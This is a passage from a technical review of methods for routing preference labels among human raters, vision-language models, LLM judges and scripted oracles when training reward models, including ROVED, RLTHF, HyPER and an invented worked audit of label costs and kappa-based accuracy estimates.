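The costlier source can be a human or a VLM, but the paper doesn't specify which one labelled the pairs in these main experiments. The simulator's reward probably supplied the labels instead, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. Five runs of PEBBLE on the drawer task alone would need 125,000 labels, or more than 100 hours of work at the pace of Christiano's contractors. If the labels did come from the simulator, the results don't show how human mistakes would affect ROVED.

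In one smaller test, the costlier source was a VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which compared single images using the *RL-VLM-F* prompts. ROVED matched or outperformed *RL-VLM-F* with 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. At five seconds each, the saved queries would take about 14 hours if run one after another. API costs limited this test to a few tasks.

### Reusing the adapted model on a related task

The networks that ROVED trains on one task can give it a better start on another. After training on opening a door, ROVED needed 2,500 costly labels on the new task to match PEBBLE with 25,000, or 90% fewer. In the other transfer tested, from closing a window to opening it, the reduction was at least 75%.

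These percentages count only the labels for the second task. Savings across both tasks can be estimated from an earlier version of the method, *Preference VLM*, or PrefVLM (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025). On each of five tasks, it used 1,000 costly labels where PEBBLE used 2,000. After transfer, it used 500. Learning to close a window and then open it would therefore take 1,500 labels instead of 4,000, a saving of 62.5%. The percentage would rise with each further task that could reuse the same model.

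PrefVLM uses the same filter and the same embedding model, LIV, although its paper calls LIV a VLM. The paper describes the costlier source as human throughout but mentions no raters, instructions or pay, so that source may also have been the simulator. ROVED added three tasks, the test with Gemini, and a second embedding model, DecisionNCE, which did slightly better than LIV on Sweep Into.

### When the cheap source is consistently wrong

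The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. Random errors have no pattern, so early in training they stand out as labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability. But a consistent error is itself a pattern, so the reward model can learn it from the cheap labels.

Suppose the embedding model gives high scores to any clip in which the gripper is near the handle, whether or not the drawer moves. After some rounds, the reward model has learned the same preference. The embedding model then ranks a new clip of a gripper hovering beside a closed drawer above a clip of an open drawer, and the reward model gives this wrong label a probability of 0.95. The divergence is 0.05, so ROVED keeps the label. If the embedding model ranks the open drawer higher in another pair, the reward model gives that correct label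 a probability of 0.05, and the divergence is 3.00. The thresholds in the example would flip the correct label, while the real ones would send the pair to the costlier source or leave it out.

Costly labels can break this cycle because they train both models. After the first 250, however, these labels come only from pairs in the middle band, and a pair doesn't fall in that band just because both models make the same mistake on it.

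The ablations address the problem only indirectly. The most relevant one is in the PrefVLM paper, not its successor. Robots trained only on filtered cheap labels did poorly. The researchers explain that the reward model learned from noisy labels and that filtering then amplified the errors, as in the drawer example.

In ROVED's ablations, success rose at first and then fell with an unadapted embedding model, and also with one adapted without the action-prediction exercise. A consistent error could cause this decline, but so could random errors when the embedding model scores new behaviour.

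A third ablation chose the pairs for the costlier source at random and also removed the filter. This version sometimes did better than PEBBLE with the same budget but did worse than full ROVED. Because both changed at once, the comparison doesn't show whether ROVED gains more from discarding bad labels or from choosing better pairs for the costlier source. The paper doesn't report how many of the kept labels were wrong for any of the ablations, though this would be easy to count by comparing the labels with the simulator's reward.

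Li and colleagues tested the filter more directly, in RIME and without a costlier source to help. They reversed some of a written oracle's labels, either at random or wherever the wrong answer already looked most plausible to the reward model. The figures are average returns over five runs on two of the tasks that ROVED uses:

| Labels reversed | Button, random errors | Button, plausible errors | Sweep Into, random errors | Sweep Into, plausible errors |
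|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,806 | 3,069 | 3,467 | 1,416 |
| 20% | 3,395 | 2,196 | 1,331 | 346 |
| 30% | 2,782 | 714 | 1,718 | 87 |
| 40% | 1,238 | 398 | 220 | 40 |

Plausible errors did more damage than random ones in every row. The runs on Sweep Into varied so much that only the general direction is meaningful, but the button results are clearer. On a simulated walker, however, plausible errors did less harm at every level.

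Errors linked to a visible feature weren't always worse than random ones. When 40% of labels were reversed, mostly on pairs with very different amounts of gripper movement, the button-pressing robot scored 2,907, more than twice its score with random errors. A pattern in the errors may even help the filter, as long as the reward model hasn't learned it.

Some evidence also suggests that the filter can handle real people's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, but the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels, and RIME did much better than PEBBLE.

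A simple safeguard would be to use a few of the costlier labels to check randomly chosen pairs that ROVED keeps. Using three of the 32 costlier labels in each round would give 30 checks after ten rounds. If 10% of the kept labels were wrong, those checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error, and if 20% were wrong, they would find about six. Ghosh and colleagues didn't try this. Slightly fewer disputed pairs would get a better label, but the checks would be the only part of the budget that could reveal an error shared by both models.

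### Asking a strong judge about unfamiliar pairs

A reward model's uncertainty can also be estimated without comparing its label with a second one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use such estimates to decide which model should judge a pair of text answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 6,800 human preferences handles the pairs with low uncertainty. The rest go to DeepSeek-R1, a more expensive large language model that reasons at length before it answers.

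For each pair, the cheap model produces a raw preference *g* and an uncertainty *u*:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \text{score difference} = \frac{g}{u}$$

φ is a numerical summary of the pair, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is large in the directions that the training pairs covered poorly. *u* is close to 1 for a familiar pair and grows as the pair looks less like the training data. With *g* = 2, the model gives its preferred answer an 88% chance if *u* is 1 and 79% if *u* is 1.5.

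Routing depends only on *u*. When *g* is near zero, the two answers are probably about equally good, and a stronger judge can't add much. A high *u* means the model lacks relevant training, which the judge may make up for. The researchers run the cheap model on both orders of each pair and average the results to reduce position bias.

They tested the rule on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which the worse answer often has the more attractive style:

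| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending a random 44% of pairs to the judge achieved 45% of the possible improvement, about what one would expect. Sending the least familiar 44% achieved 69%. On RewardBench, an easier set, sending 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, and sending every pair raised it to 92.3%.

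The judge isn't better on every kind of pair. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, the cheap model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%. Combining them raised the score to 98.3% because they made different mistakes.

Unfamiliar pairs take the judge longer, so counting calls underestimates the time used. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds, almost exactly as long as sending 42.5% chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy, at 90.6% against 89.1%.

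The gains shrank when the labels were used for training. A language model trained without the judge won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge labelled the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it labelled a similar number of random pairs. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a difference of about one point could be chance.

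This method can also miss consistent errors. If the people who labelled the training set favoured long answers, the cheap model would score them higher too, and *u* would stay low on familiar pairs. But the cheap model learned from human labels and doesn't retrain on its own, so its mistakes don't reinforce themselves as they can in ROVED. The two signals also pick out different pairs. ROVED keeps a cheap label when the reward model scores both options about equally, even if the pair is unlike anything in its training data, whereas a rule based on *u* would send that pair to the costlier source. A team could route a pair when either signal is high, though neither group has tested the combination.

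## HyPER: learning which pairs need a human

ROVED requests a better label when the cheap label looks wrong. HyPER, a method for pairs of text answers, requests a human label when that label should improve the reward model trained on the data. The two rules can pick different pairs because the human label is sometimes the wrong one. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a well-chosen mix of human and machine labels trained a better reward model than either kind alone.

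### Scoring a mix without training on it

HyPER learns from a dataset in which every pair has both kinds of label. The researchers built one called MultiPref, with more than 10,000 pairs of answers to prompts from open sources. Crowd workers on the platform Prolific labelled the pairs, and so did GPT-4. The researchers could then build any mix by choosing one of the two labels for each pair. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes the method:

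1. Train reward models on different mixes and score each one on RewardBench.
2. Summarise each mix as a list of counts, such as how many pairs with long prompts, or with very similar answers, went to people.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the counts.
4. Simulate new mixes, predict their scores without training on them, and choose the mix with the highest prediction.

The quadratic form allows human labels to help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of one kind, people label *x* hundred of them, and the fitted curve (with invented numbers) is

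$$\text{score} = 70 + 1.2x - 0.1x^2$$

The prediction is 70 with no human labels, 73.6 with 600 and 72 with all 1,000. The prediction can fall as people label more pairs because each human label replaces a machine label, which may have been the better one. The regression uses only counts, so it can help estimate how many pairs of this kind people should label, about 600, but choosing which 600 requires other features.

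### What the mix achieved

On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels trained a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda and colleagues report gains of 7–13% on RewardBench over using labels from only one source. The method also worked with other base models and on datasets the predictor had not seen. Miranda and colleagues report that a mix beat all-human labels on Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm.

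The gain was only 2–3% on other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several answers. This smaller figure is probably the better guide, because the search chose the mix for its predicted RewardBench score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that gains in RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently bring gains on newer benchmarks.

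The researchers had already paid for human labels on all of MultiPref, so the 37% is also not money saved. A team saves money only when it reuses the predictor on unlabelled pairs, which makes the results on new datasets more important for a budget.

The test for routing is whether it beats a random mix with the same number of human labels. Beating human labels alone and model labels alone doesn't prove that the routing works, because two sources with different errors might do better together however a team divides the pairs. A later method, RLTHF, beat a random mix by a wide margin.

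Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests, where complexity means the number of goals, constraints and requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the language model. Sending the hardest pairs to people could therefore waste much of the budget.

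### Performance instead of agreement

If the goal is agreement with people, no mix can beat all-human labels, because a machine label can only match the human one or differ from it. HyPER can select a mostly machine-labelled mix because it scores each mix by how well the reward model trained on it performs.

Kappa can't make this distinction. Suppose a person and a language model both label 100 pairs of each of two kinds. For each kind, they agree on 75 pairs, all correctly, and kappa is 0.50.

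| | Disputes the person gets right | Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 20 of 25 | 95% | 80% |
| Second kind | 5 of 25 | 80% | 95% |

A team should send the first kind of pair to people and the second to the model. The two kinds have the same kappa, but a reward model's test score can distinguish them because it will tend to fall when people label the second kind.

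This target has two drawbacks. Each data point for HyPER's predictor requires training a reward model, whereas a kappa requires only an audit set. The choice of benchmark also determines what counts as a good label, so if the benchmark gives higher scores to long answers, the search will tend to select whichever source prefers them.

### RLTHF: finding the machine's likely errors

RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, starts with machine labels and looks for the ones to correct. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested it on HH-RLHF, a set of 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and a reward model trained on its labels. The researchers then calculated, for each pair,

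$$\Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

where "chosen" is the answer that GPT-4o preferred. They sorted the pairs by Δ, from highest to lowest. The resulting curve bends sharply near the top, at a point they call the elbow, and again near the bottom, at the knee. Accuracy is high above the elbow and low below the knee. With the elbow at 3 and the knee at 0 (invented values), the method treats pairs like this:

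| Δ | Probability the reward model gives GPT-4o's label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | Keep the label |
| 1 | 73% | Keep it only if it is far enough above the knee |
| −2 | 12% | Ask a person, if the budget allows |
| −4 | 2% | Flip the label |

Flipping starts at −3, the mirror image of the elbow. ROVED has similar bands, but RLTHF takes its boundaries from the shape of the curve.

A new reward model then trains on the kept machine labels and four copies of each human label, and the process repeats. Each round uses the same random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of its pairs per round. After six rounds, people have labeled 6% of the full dataset. The last reward model then labels the full dataset, and a language model trains on those labels with DPO.

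| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the last reward model | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all-human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare each language model after DPO with the same model before it, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RLTHF leads all-human labels by a little over two points on both datasets. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, not counting variation between training runs, so this lead is less certain than RLTHF's lead over machine labels on HH-RLHF.

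Each human label that HyPER placed raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random human labels added only one or two points, roughly as expected, since labelling a random 6% of pairs corrects about 6% of the errors.

Human labels on 6% of the pairs could directly correct at most 6% of the dataset, even if those pairs were chosen perfectly. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose by 15 points, so most of the improvement must have come from the reward model applying what it learned to pairs that no person had labelled.

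Choosing the right pairs was not enough to achieve this. In an ablation that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF after five rounds. Without adding extra copies of human labels and removing doubtful machine labels, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). The corrections were apparently too few to outweigh the machine errors still in the training data.

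### The "human" labels in RLTHF

Whenever the method called for a human label, the researchers used one from the existing dataset instead of asking a new rater. They considered the original labels too noisy, so they first trained a reward model on all of them and flipped every label that disagreed with the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout, including in the all-human comparison.

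The flips probably corrected more errors than they introduced. On HH-RLHF, DPO on the flipped labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, against 51.0% for the original labels. But a reward model had made the flipped labels more consistent, which should make them easier for another reward model to predict. The original human labels match the flipped ones on 75% of HH-RLHF pairs, almost exactly GPT-4o's accuracy on the test pairs, so by this standard the original raters were no better than GPT-4o. A team whose raters make ordinary mistakes should therefore test the method on its own data before expecting to match all-human training with 6% of the labels.

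RLTHF also shares ROVED's weakness with consistent errors, though it has a small safeguard. Before the first round, people check a few pairs from the top of the list, fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. On HH-RLHF that is at most 161 pairs, enough to notice a major misunderstanding of the task but not a bias confined to a rare kind of pair.

### People, language models and tools

The labels that Liu and colleagues collected for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, show why it helps to split pairs by the kind of question they raise. Their annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code to see whether it worked, but they made the final judgement themselves. The researchers then labelled these pairs again in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

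| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

If there were no ties and the order was random, the first two rows correspond to kappas of about 0.50 and 0.62 on objective pairs, and 0.26 and 0.52 on subjective ones. Agreement was 6 points higher for people than for language models on objective pairs and 13 points higher on subjective ones. Adding language models to human work raised agreement by another 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 on subjective ones, where there is less to look up or run.

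The reference labels favour the combined methods, because the original annotators also used language models and other tools. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary inconsistency. People without tools differed from the reference on 24% of subjective pairs, so a failure to check facts may not explain all of their 19% disagreement on objective pairs.

A separate experiment measured how the tools affected training. The same annotators labeled three similar subsets of pairs, and each set of labels was used to train a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

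| What the annotators had | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on each pair from a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes described the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge that pair. Before this test, the three subsets' scores had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from people working unaided could be noise, but the extra 2.1 points from tools probably aren't. The researchers don't report this gain separately for objective and subjective pairs, though about three quarters of their data was objective.

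In this case, agreement with the reference was not a direct measure of a label's value for training. In another test, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3, even though language-model labels matched the reference on 75% of objective pairs.

Each of these careful labels took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. A team can limit the expense by using tools only on objective pairs, but sorting the pairs also introduces errors. Language models decided which pairs were objective, and people agreed with them on 87.4% of a sample of 500, so about one pair in eight would go to the wrong group.

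### Split votes on images

None of these three methods used images. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler kind of routing to build a content moderation benchmark. Each case combines an image, a text and a platform rule, and the label records, among other things, whether there is enough evidence to apply the rule. The labels are for single cases, not preference pairs, but the same voting scheme would work for either.

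GPT-5.5 and Claude-4.6 each judged every case twice. If the four judgements split 3–1 or 2–2, the case went to experts. They used the votes only to locate the problem, and removed the case if they couldn't settle it. Unanimous cases stayed in the benchmark, but experts audited 300 of them at random for errors that the two models might share. The benchmark therefore keeps both easy and disputed cases, unlike the high-agreement sets on which Metcalf's walkers mostly did worse.

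Experts reviewed 1,161 cases with split votes. They confirmed the majority judgement in 651, revised or resolved 440 and removed 86. These counts add up to 1,177, so at least one of the published figures is slightly wrong. The 440 include ties, which had no majority to overturn, so they don't measure how often the majority was wrong. A split vote was still a useful signal, because experts revised, resolved or removed more than a third of these cases.

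The benchmark ended up with 2,166 cases. By these counts, the models' votes split on about half of them, and experts checked the labels of roughly two thirds, including the audit. The votes therefore saved only about a third of the checking. They would save more on material where the models split less often.

The value of a unanimous vote depends on how independent the judgements are. Suppose there are two possible answers and each judgement is right 80% of the time:

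| How the errors relate | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| All four judgements are independent | 0.4% |
| Each model always repeats itself, but the two models are independent | 6% |
| Both models make the same errors | 20% |

For the second row, both models are right in 0.80² = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.20² = 4%, so 4 of every 68 unanimous labels are wrong.

The benchmark's results suggest that the two voting models might share a tendency to decide cases that have too little evidence. When Lu and colleagues tested models on such cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 33–54% of them, depending on the type of content, and GPT-5.4 recognised 14–34%. The voting models may have done better, because they had a more detailed guideline and one of them was newer. But if both still decided too readily, they could agree unanimously on a case that nobody could decide from the evidence,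 and only the audit would catch the error.

An audit of 300 unanimous cases can measure this risk fairly well. If it found no errors, the error rate among unanimous cases would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it found 15, the rate would be about 5%, or about 55 wrong labels among the roughly 1,100 unanimous cases. Correcting those 15 would leave about 40, so the team would need to check more unanimous cases or find out what the errors had in common.

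### What to test on images and video

The results for HyPER, RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2 all come from text, so we can't assume that the shares of human labels (37% and 6–7%) or the agreement rates hold for visual pairs until they are tested there.

HyPER would need different features for a robot task, because every pair has the same one-sentence goal and the length and complexity of the prompt can't distinguish one pair from another. More useful features might be the visual difference between the two items, the size of the detail that decides between them, or whether the robot's hand hides the object. To test these features, a team could collect human and VLM labels for the same pairs, train on different mixes of the two, and check whether the regression predicts the results of mixes it hasn't seen. The chosen mix should then beat a random mix with the same number of human labels. The regression's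 target should be task success, which varies so much between runs that each mix may need several runs.

RLTHF depends on machine errors collecting at the bottom of the sorted list. Position bias might produce that pattern if the order within each pair is shuffled, but a consistent error, such as mistaking a nearby gripper for a firm grip, might not. A team can check by having people label several hundred random pairs, then sorting the pairs by Δ and counting the VLM's errors in each tenth of the list. If the top tenth contains nearly as many errors as the bottom, the method will send people to the wrong pairs.

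The Skywork-Reward-V2 results raise the question of which tools would help with visual labels. A search engine can't show whether a drawer opened further, but slow motion, a second camera or the simulator's measurements might. The closest evidence is the Gran Turismo study, where the game's data helped the VLM but the human raters saw only video. Giving human raters the same data on pairs they have already judged from video alone would show whether tools improve human visual labels too.

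## A worked audit: choosing a source for each kind of pair

HyPER and RLTHF use thousands of existing labels to learn where to send each pair. A team just starting can learn a lot from a few hundred pairs if all three sources label every pair. No published study appears to have done this and reported all three kappas, so the audit below is invented.

A team training a simulated robot to open a drawer sorts pairs of videos of the robot into three kinds. In outcome pairs, the robot succeeds in one video and fails in the other. In manner pairs, it succeeds in both, but moves smoothly in one and hesitates in the other. Contact pairs differ only in a fine detail, such as whether the gripper holds the handle or just rests against it. A written oracle, a human rater and a VLM each label 100 pairs of each kind, in shuffled order and without ties.

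| Kappa between | Oracle and human | VLM and human | Oracle and VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome pairs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Manner pairs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Contact pairs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With this design, kappa is 2p_o − 1, so a kappa of 0.90 means the oracle and the human agreed on 95 of the 100 pairs.

When the three labels are not all the same, two sources agree and the third is in the minority. The counts imply that on manner pairs the oracle was in the minority 31 times, the VLM 11 times and the human 9 times. On contact pairs, the VLM was in the minority 31 times, the oracle 16 times and the human 14 times. The source most often in the minority may be the weakest, but two weak sources can also outvote a good one by chance.

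### Accuracy from three kappas

A better estimate starts from how two sources come to agree. Suppose source *i* is wrong with probability *e*_i and source *j* with probability *e*_j, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p_o = (1-e_i)(1-e_j) + e_i e_j = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

Since kappa is 2p_o − 1 here, this gives

$$\kappa_{ij} = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

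The quantity 1 − 2*e* is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin toss. A single kappa can't separate the two sources' errors, but three kappas can. Multiplying the two kappas that involve source *i* and dividing by the third cancels the other sources:

$$(1-2e_i)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\,\kappa_{ik}}{\kappa_{jk}}$$

For the human on manner pairs, (1 − 2*e*)² is 0.20 × 0.60/0.16 = 0.75. The square root is 0.87, so the human is right about 93% of the time. The table gives (1 − 2*e*)² for each source, with the accuracy in brackets.

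| | Oracle | Human | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome pairs | 0.83 (96%) | 0.97 (99%) | 0.66 (91%) |
| Manner pairs | 0.05 (62%) | 0.75 (93%) | 0.48 (85%) |
| Contact pairs | 0.24 (74%) | 0.67 (91%) | 0.015 (56%) |

By these estimates, the human was right on about 10 of the 14 contact pairs where the oracle and the VLM both gave the opposite label. A majority vote would have replaced those correct labels with wrong ones.

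*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equations to estimate the accuracy of programs, crowd workers and other noisy sources without true labels. The method also has to assume that the sources do better than chance on average, because three sources that were wrong 90% of the time would produce the same kappas as three that were right 90% of the time.

### The cost of an equally informative label

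A source that is right 75% of the time has an error rate *e* of 25% and gives, on average, 75 right labels and 25 wrong ones in every hundred. The lead of right labels over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of labels *n*, while the random variation in that lead grows only with √*n*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (1 − 2*e*)√*n*. Matching *n* perfect labels therefore takes *n*/(1 − 2*e*)² labels from the weaker source, or four times as many at 75% accuracy. Dividing the price of a label by (1 − 2*e*)² gives the cost of matching the information in one perfect label.

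Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar relation for preference training. When labels flip at random with probability *e*, their bound on the trained model's error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. Halving 1 − 2*e* doubles the bound, and four times as many labels bring it back down. This is an upper limit for a simplified kind of model, so the price rule is a guide and not a forecast.

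At an assumed $0.50 for a human label and $0.02 for a VLM label, the costs are:

| Cost of an equally informative label | Human | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome pairs | $0.51 | $0.03 |
| Manner pairs | $0.67 | $0.04 |
| Contact pairs | $0.75 | $1.33 |

On contact pairs, the VLM's price is 25 times lower, but it takes about 44 of its labels to match one human label.

The audit's error rates are also useful in training. For an error rate *e*, the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose weights the DPO penalty for the observed label by (1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), then subtracts the penalty for the opposite label, weighted by *e*/(1 − 2*e*). For human labels on contact pairs, the weights are 1.11 and 0.11. For the VLM's labels they are 4.58 and 3.58, so the two terms nearly cancel and chance variation in the labels has a large effect on training.

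A team with a fixed budget must also decide whether to collect several labels per pair or label more pairs. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) shows that one label per item is the best choice when workers are accurate enough. In its experiments, this held even when workers were much less accurate than the theory required. Repeated labels are therefore mainly useful for the audit, where the team needs to measure how reliable each source is.

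### Choosing a source

For outcome pairs, the team should use the oracle. It is right about 96% of the time, and once someone has written it, each label costs almost nothing. On a real robot with no record of the drawer's position, the VLM would be a good substitute at about 3 cents a label.

For manner pairs, the team should use the VLM, which provides the same information as a human for about a sixteenth of the cost. The team can have people label a random sample to correct the VLM's average bias, as DeDPO does.

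The price rule alone would select the oracle here too, because a free source with any information has a cost of zero, even if it is right only 62% of the time. But the rule assumes random errors, and an oracle's errors usually follow from its code. If this oracle always prefers the robot that finishes sooner, a reward model will learn to reward speed, however many labels it is trained on. The kappas can't show this, because an oracle that errs at random in 38% of pairs could produce the same kappas. Someone has to watch the 31 manner pairs on which the human and the VLM outvoted the oracle. If the oracle chose the faster robot in 29 of them, the cause is a rule in its code.

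The same problem may exist in standard benchmarks. In *VLP* (2025), two training methods did about as well with a vision-language model's labels as with scripted ones, and sometimes better. *VLP* suggests this is because the simulator's reward may misstate the goals of three tasks (pressing a button, closing a drawer and opening a window), but it did not test this explanation separately.

For contact pairs, the team should use human labels for now. The VLM is barely better than chance, and the oracle in this example accounts for the drawer's position but not for how firmly the gripper holds it. If the simulator records contact forces, a new oracle that uses them might beat both, but it would need its own audit.

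### Published prices and times

The choice between a human rater and the VLM depends only on the ratio of their prices. The VLM gives more information per dollar if its label costs less than 68% of the human price on outcome pairs, 64% on manner pairs and about 2% on contact pairs. The first two conditions are easy to meet, so accurate prices matter only for the contact pairs.

Labelling times vary with the material. In their December 2025 slides on *PRIMT*, Wang and colleagues put 10,000 human labels at about 84 hours, or 30 seconds each. In *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), people took an average of 9.4 seconds to compare two ways of outlining objects in an image. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each label would cost 17 cents in the first case and 5 cents in the second.

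The careful text labels that Liu and colleagues collected in 2025 cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, so the assumed $0.50 is reasonable for work that needs close attention. Over that range, human labels on contact pairs cost $0.15 to $1.05 for the same amount of information that costs $1.33 from the VLM.

The assumed 2 cents for a VLM label may be too low for a large open model. In Wu and colleagues' drawer-opening comparison, which used eight graphics cards, each usable label took about 67 seconds with *RL-VLM-F* and 48 with *SPEAR*, including time lost to abstentions. At an assumed $1 per card per hour, that comes to about 15 and 11 cents. At 15 cents, the VLM would still be the better purchase on manner pairs, where a 50-cent human label becomes better only when a VLM label reaches 32 cents. On contact pairs, the same price would raise the VLM's cost to $10.

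Commercial models differ more in price than in accuracy. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight language models as judges of citations, using the prices that providers charged in June 2026. They report relative prices, not dollars. These four judges decided whether a web source was relevant to a claim:

| Judge | Price relative to the cheapest | Kappa with the reference labels | Relative cost of equal information |
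|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.523 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.636 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.463 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.551 | 161 |

The last column divides the price by kappa squared, treating the reference labels as correct. It is approximate because 79% of the sources were relevant and because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 helped to produce the reference labels, but no plausible correction would offset a 49-fold difference in price. The task was text only, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own videos before buying the cheapest model. Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar overall scores could differ considerably in strictness, and the price rule does not account for this bias.

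Recent figures for the cost of writing an oracle are hard to find. OpenAI's backflip reward took two hours to write. At an assumed $100 an hour, an oracle for outcome pairs that took as long would cost $200. It would become cheaper than human labels after about 470 pairs and cheaper than the VLM's labels after about 7,900. A robot in training can easily produce that many pairs, but finding and fixing a loophole like the one in the CoastRunners reward could take far longer than two hours.

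### Shared errors and hard pairs

The three-kappa formula fails when two sources make the same mistakes. Suppose all three sources are right 80% of the time, so that 1 − 2*e* = 0.6 for each. With independent errors, every kappa is 0.36 and the formula gives the right answer. If the human and the VLM share some of their errors, their kappa might rise to 0.60 while the other two stay at 0.36. The formula then gives

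$$\text{human and VLM: } \frac{0.36 \times 0.60}{0.36} = 0.60, \qquad \text{oracle: } \frac{0.36 \times 0.36}{0.60} = 0.22$$

It estimates 89% accuracy for the human and the VLM and 73% for the oracle, although all three are equally accurate. The same effect could partly explain the oracle's low estimate on manner pairs.

*VARP* (2025), which trains robots from VLM labels, reports that people and VLMs both struggle to compare two attempts from their final images when the end states are almost identical. Labels from final images alone were right 68% of the time on such pairs. Drawing each attempt's path onto its image reduced the number of wrong labels.

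Hard pairs can distort the estimates even when no two sources share a bias. Suppose every source gets the easy half of the pairs right and guesses on the hard half. Each source is then right 75% of the time, so the true value of (1 − 2*e*)² is 0.25. But any two sources agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, which makes every kappa 0.50. The formula therefore gives 0.50 for every source, which implies 85% accuracy instead of the true 75%. To avoid this, the team should separate close calls from clear ones within each kind of pair.

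In the image-outlining study, people agreed with the written oracle less often on harder pairs. The oracle measured how well each outline overlapped the correct one. People chose the same outline as the oracle in 96.7% of easy pairs, 95.3% of medium pairs and 84.0% of hard pairs, where the two outlines scored almost the same. If the answers were balanced, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.91 and 0.68.

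### Too few pairs for a small kappa

With balanced labels, the formula for kappa's standard error used for RideWay simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa^2}{n}}$$

The kappa between the oracle and the VLM on 100 contact pairs is 0.06, and its standard error is 0.10, larger than the kappa itself. The human's estimate is calculated by dividing by this kappa, so a small change in the kappa has a large effect. If the oracle and the VLM had agreed on 57 pairs instead of 53, their kappa would be 0.14. An equally informative label would then cost $1.75 from the human and $0.57 from the VLM, making the VLM the cheaper source instead of the human. Since a difference of four pairs can reverse the order, the audit does not settle which source is the better value on contact pairs.

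Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 2,500 pairs. At 50 cents each, the human labels alone would cost $1,250, which may be more than the team hoped to save.

### A second human rater

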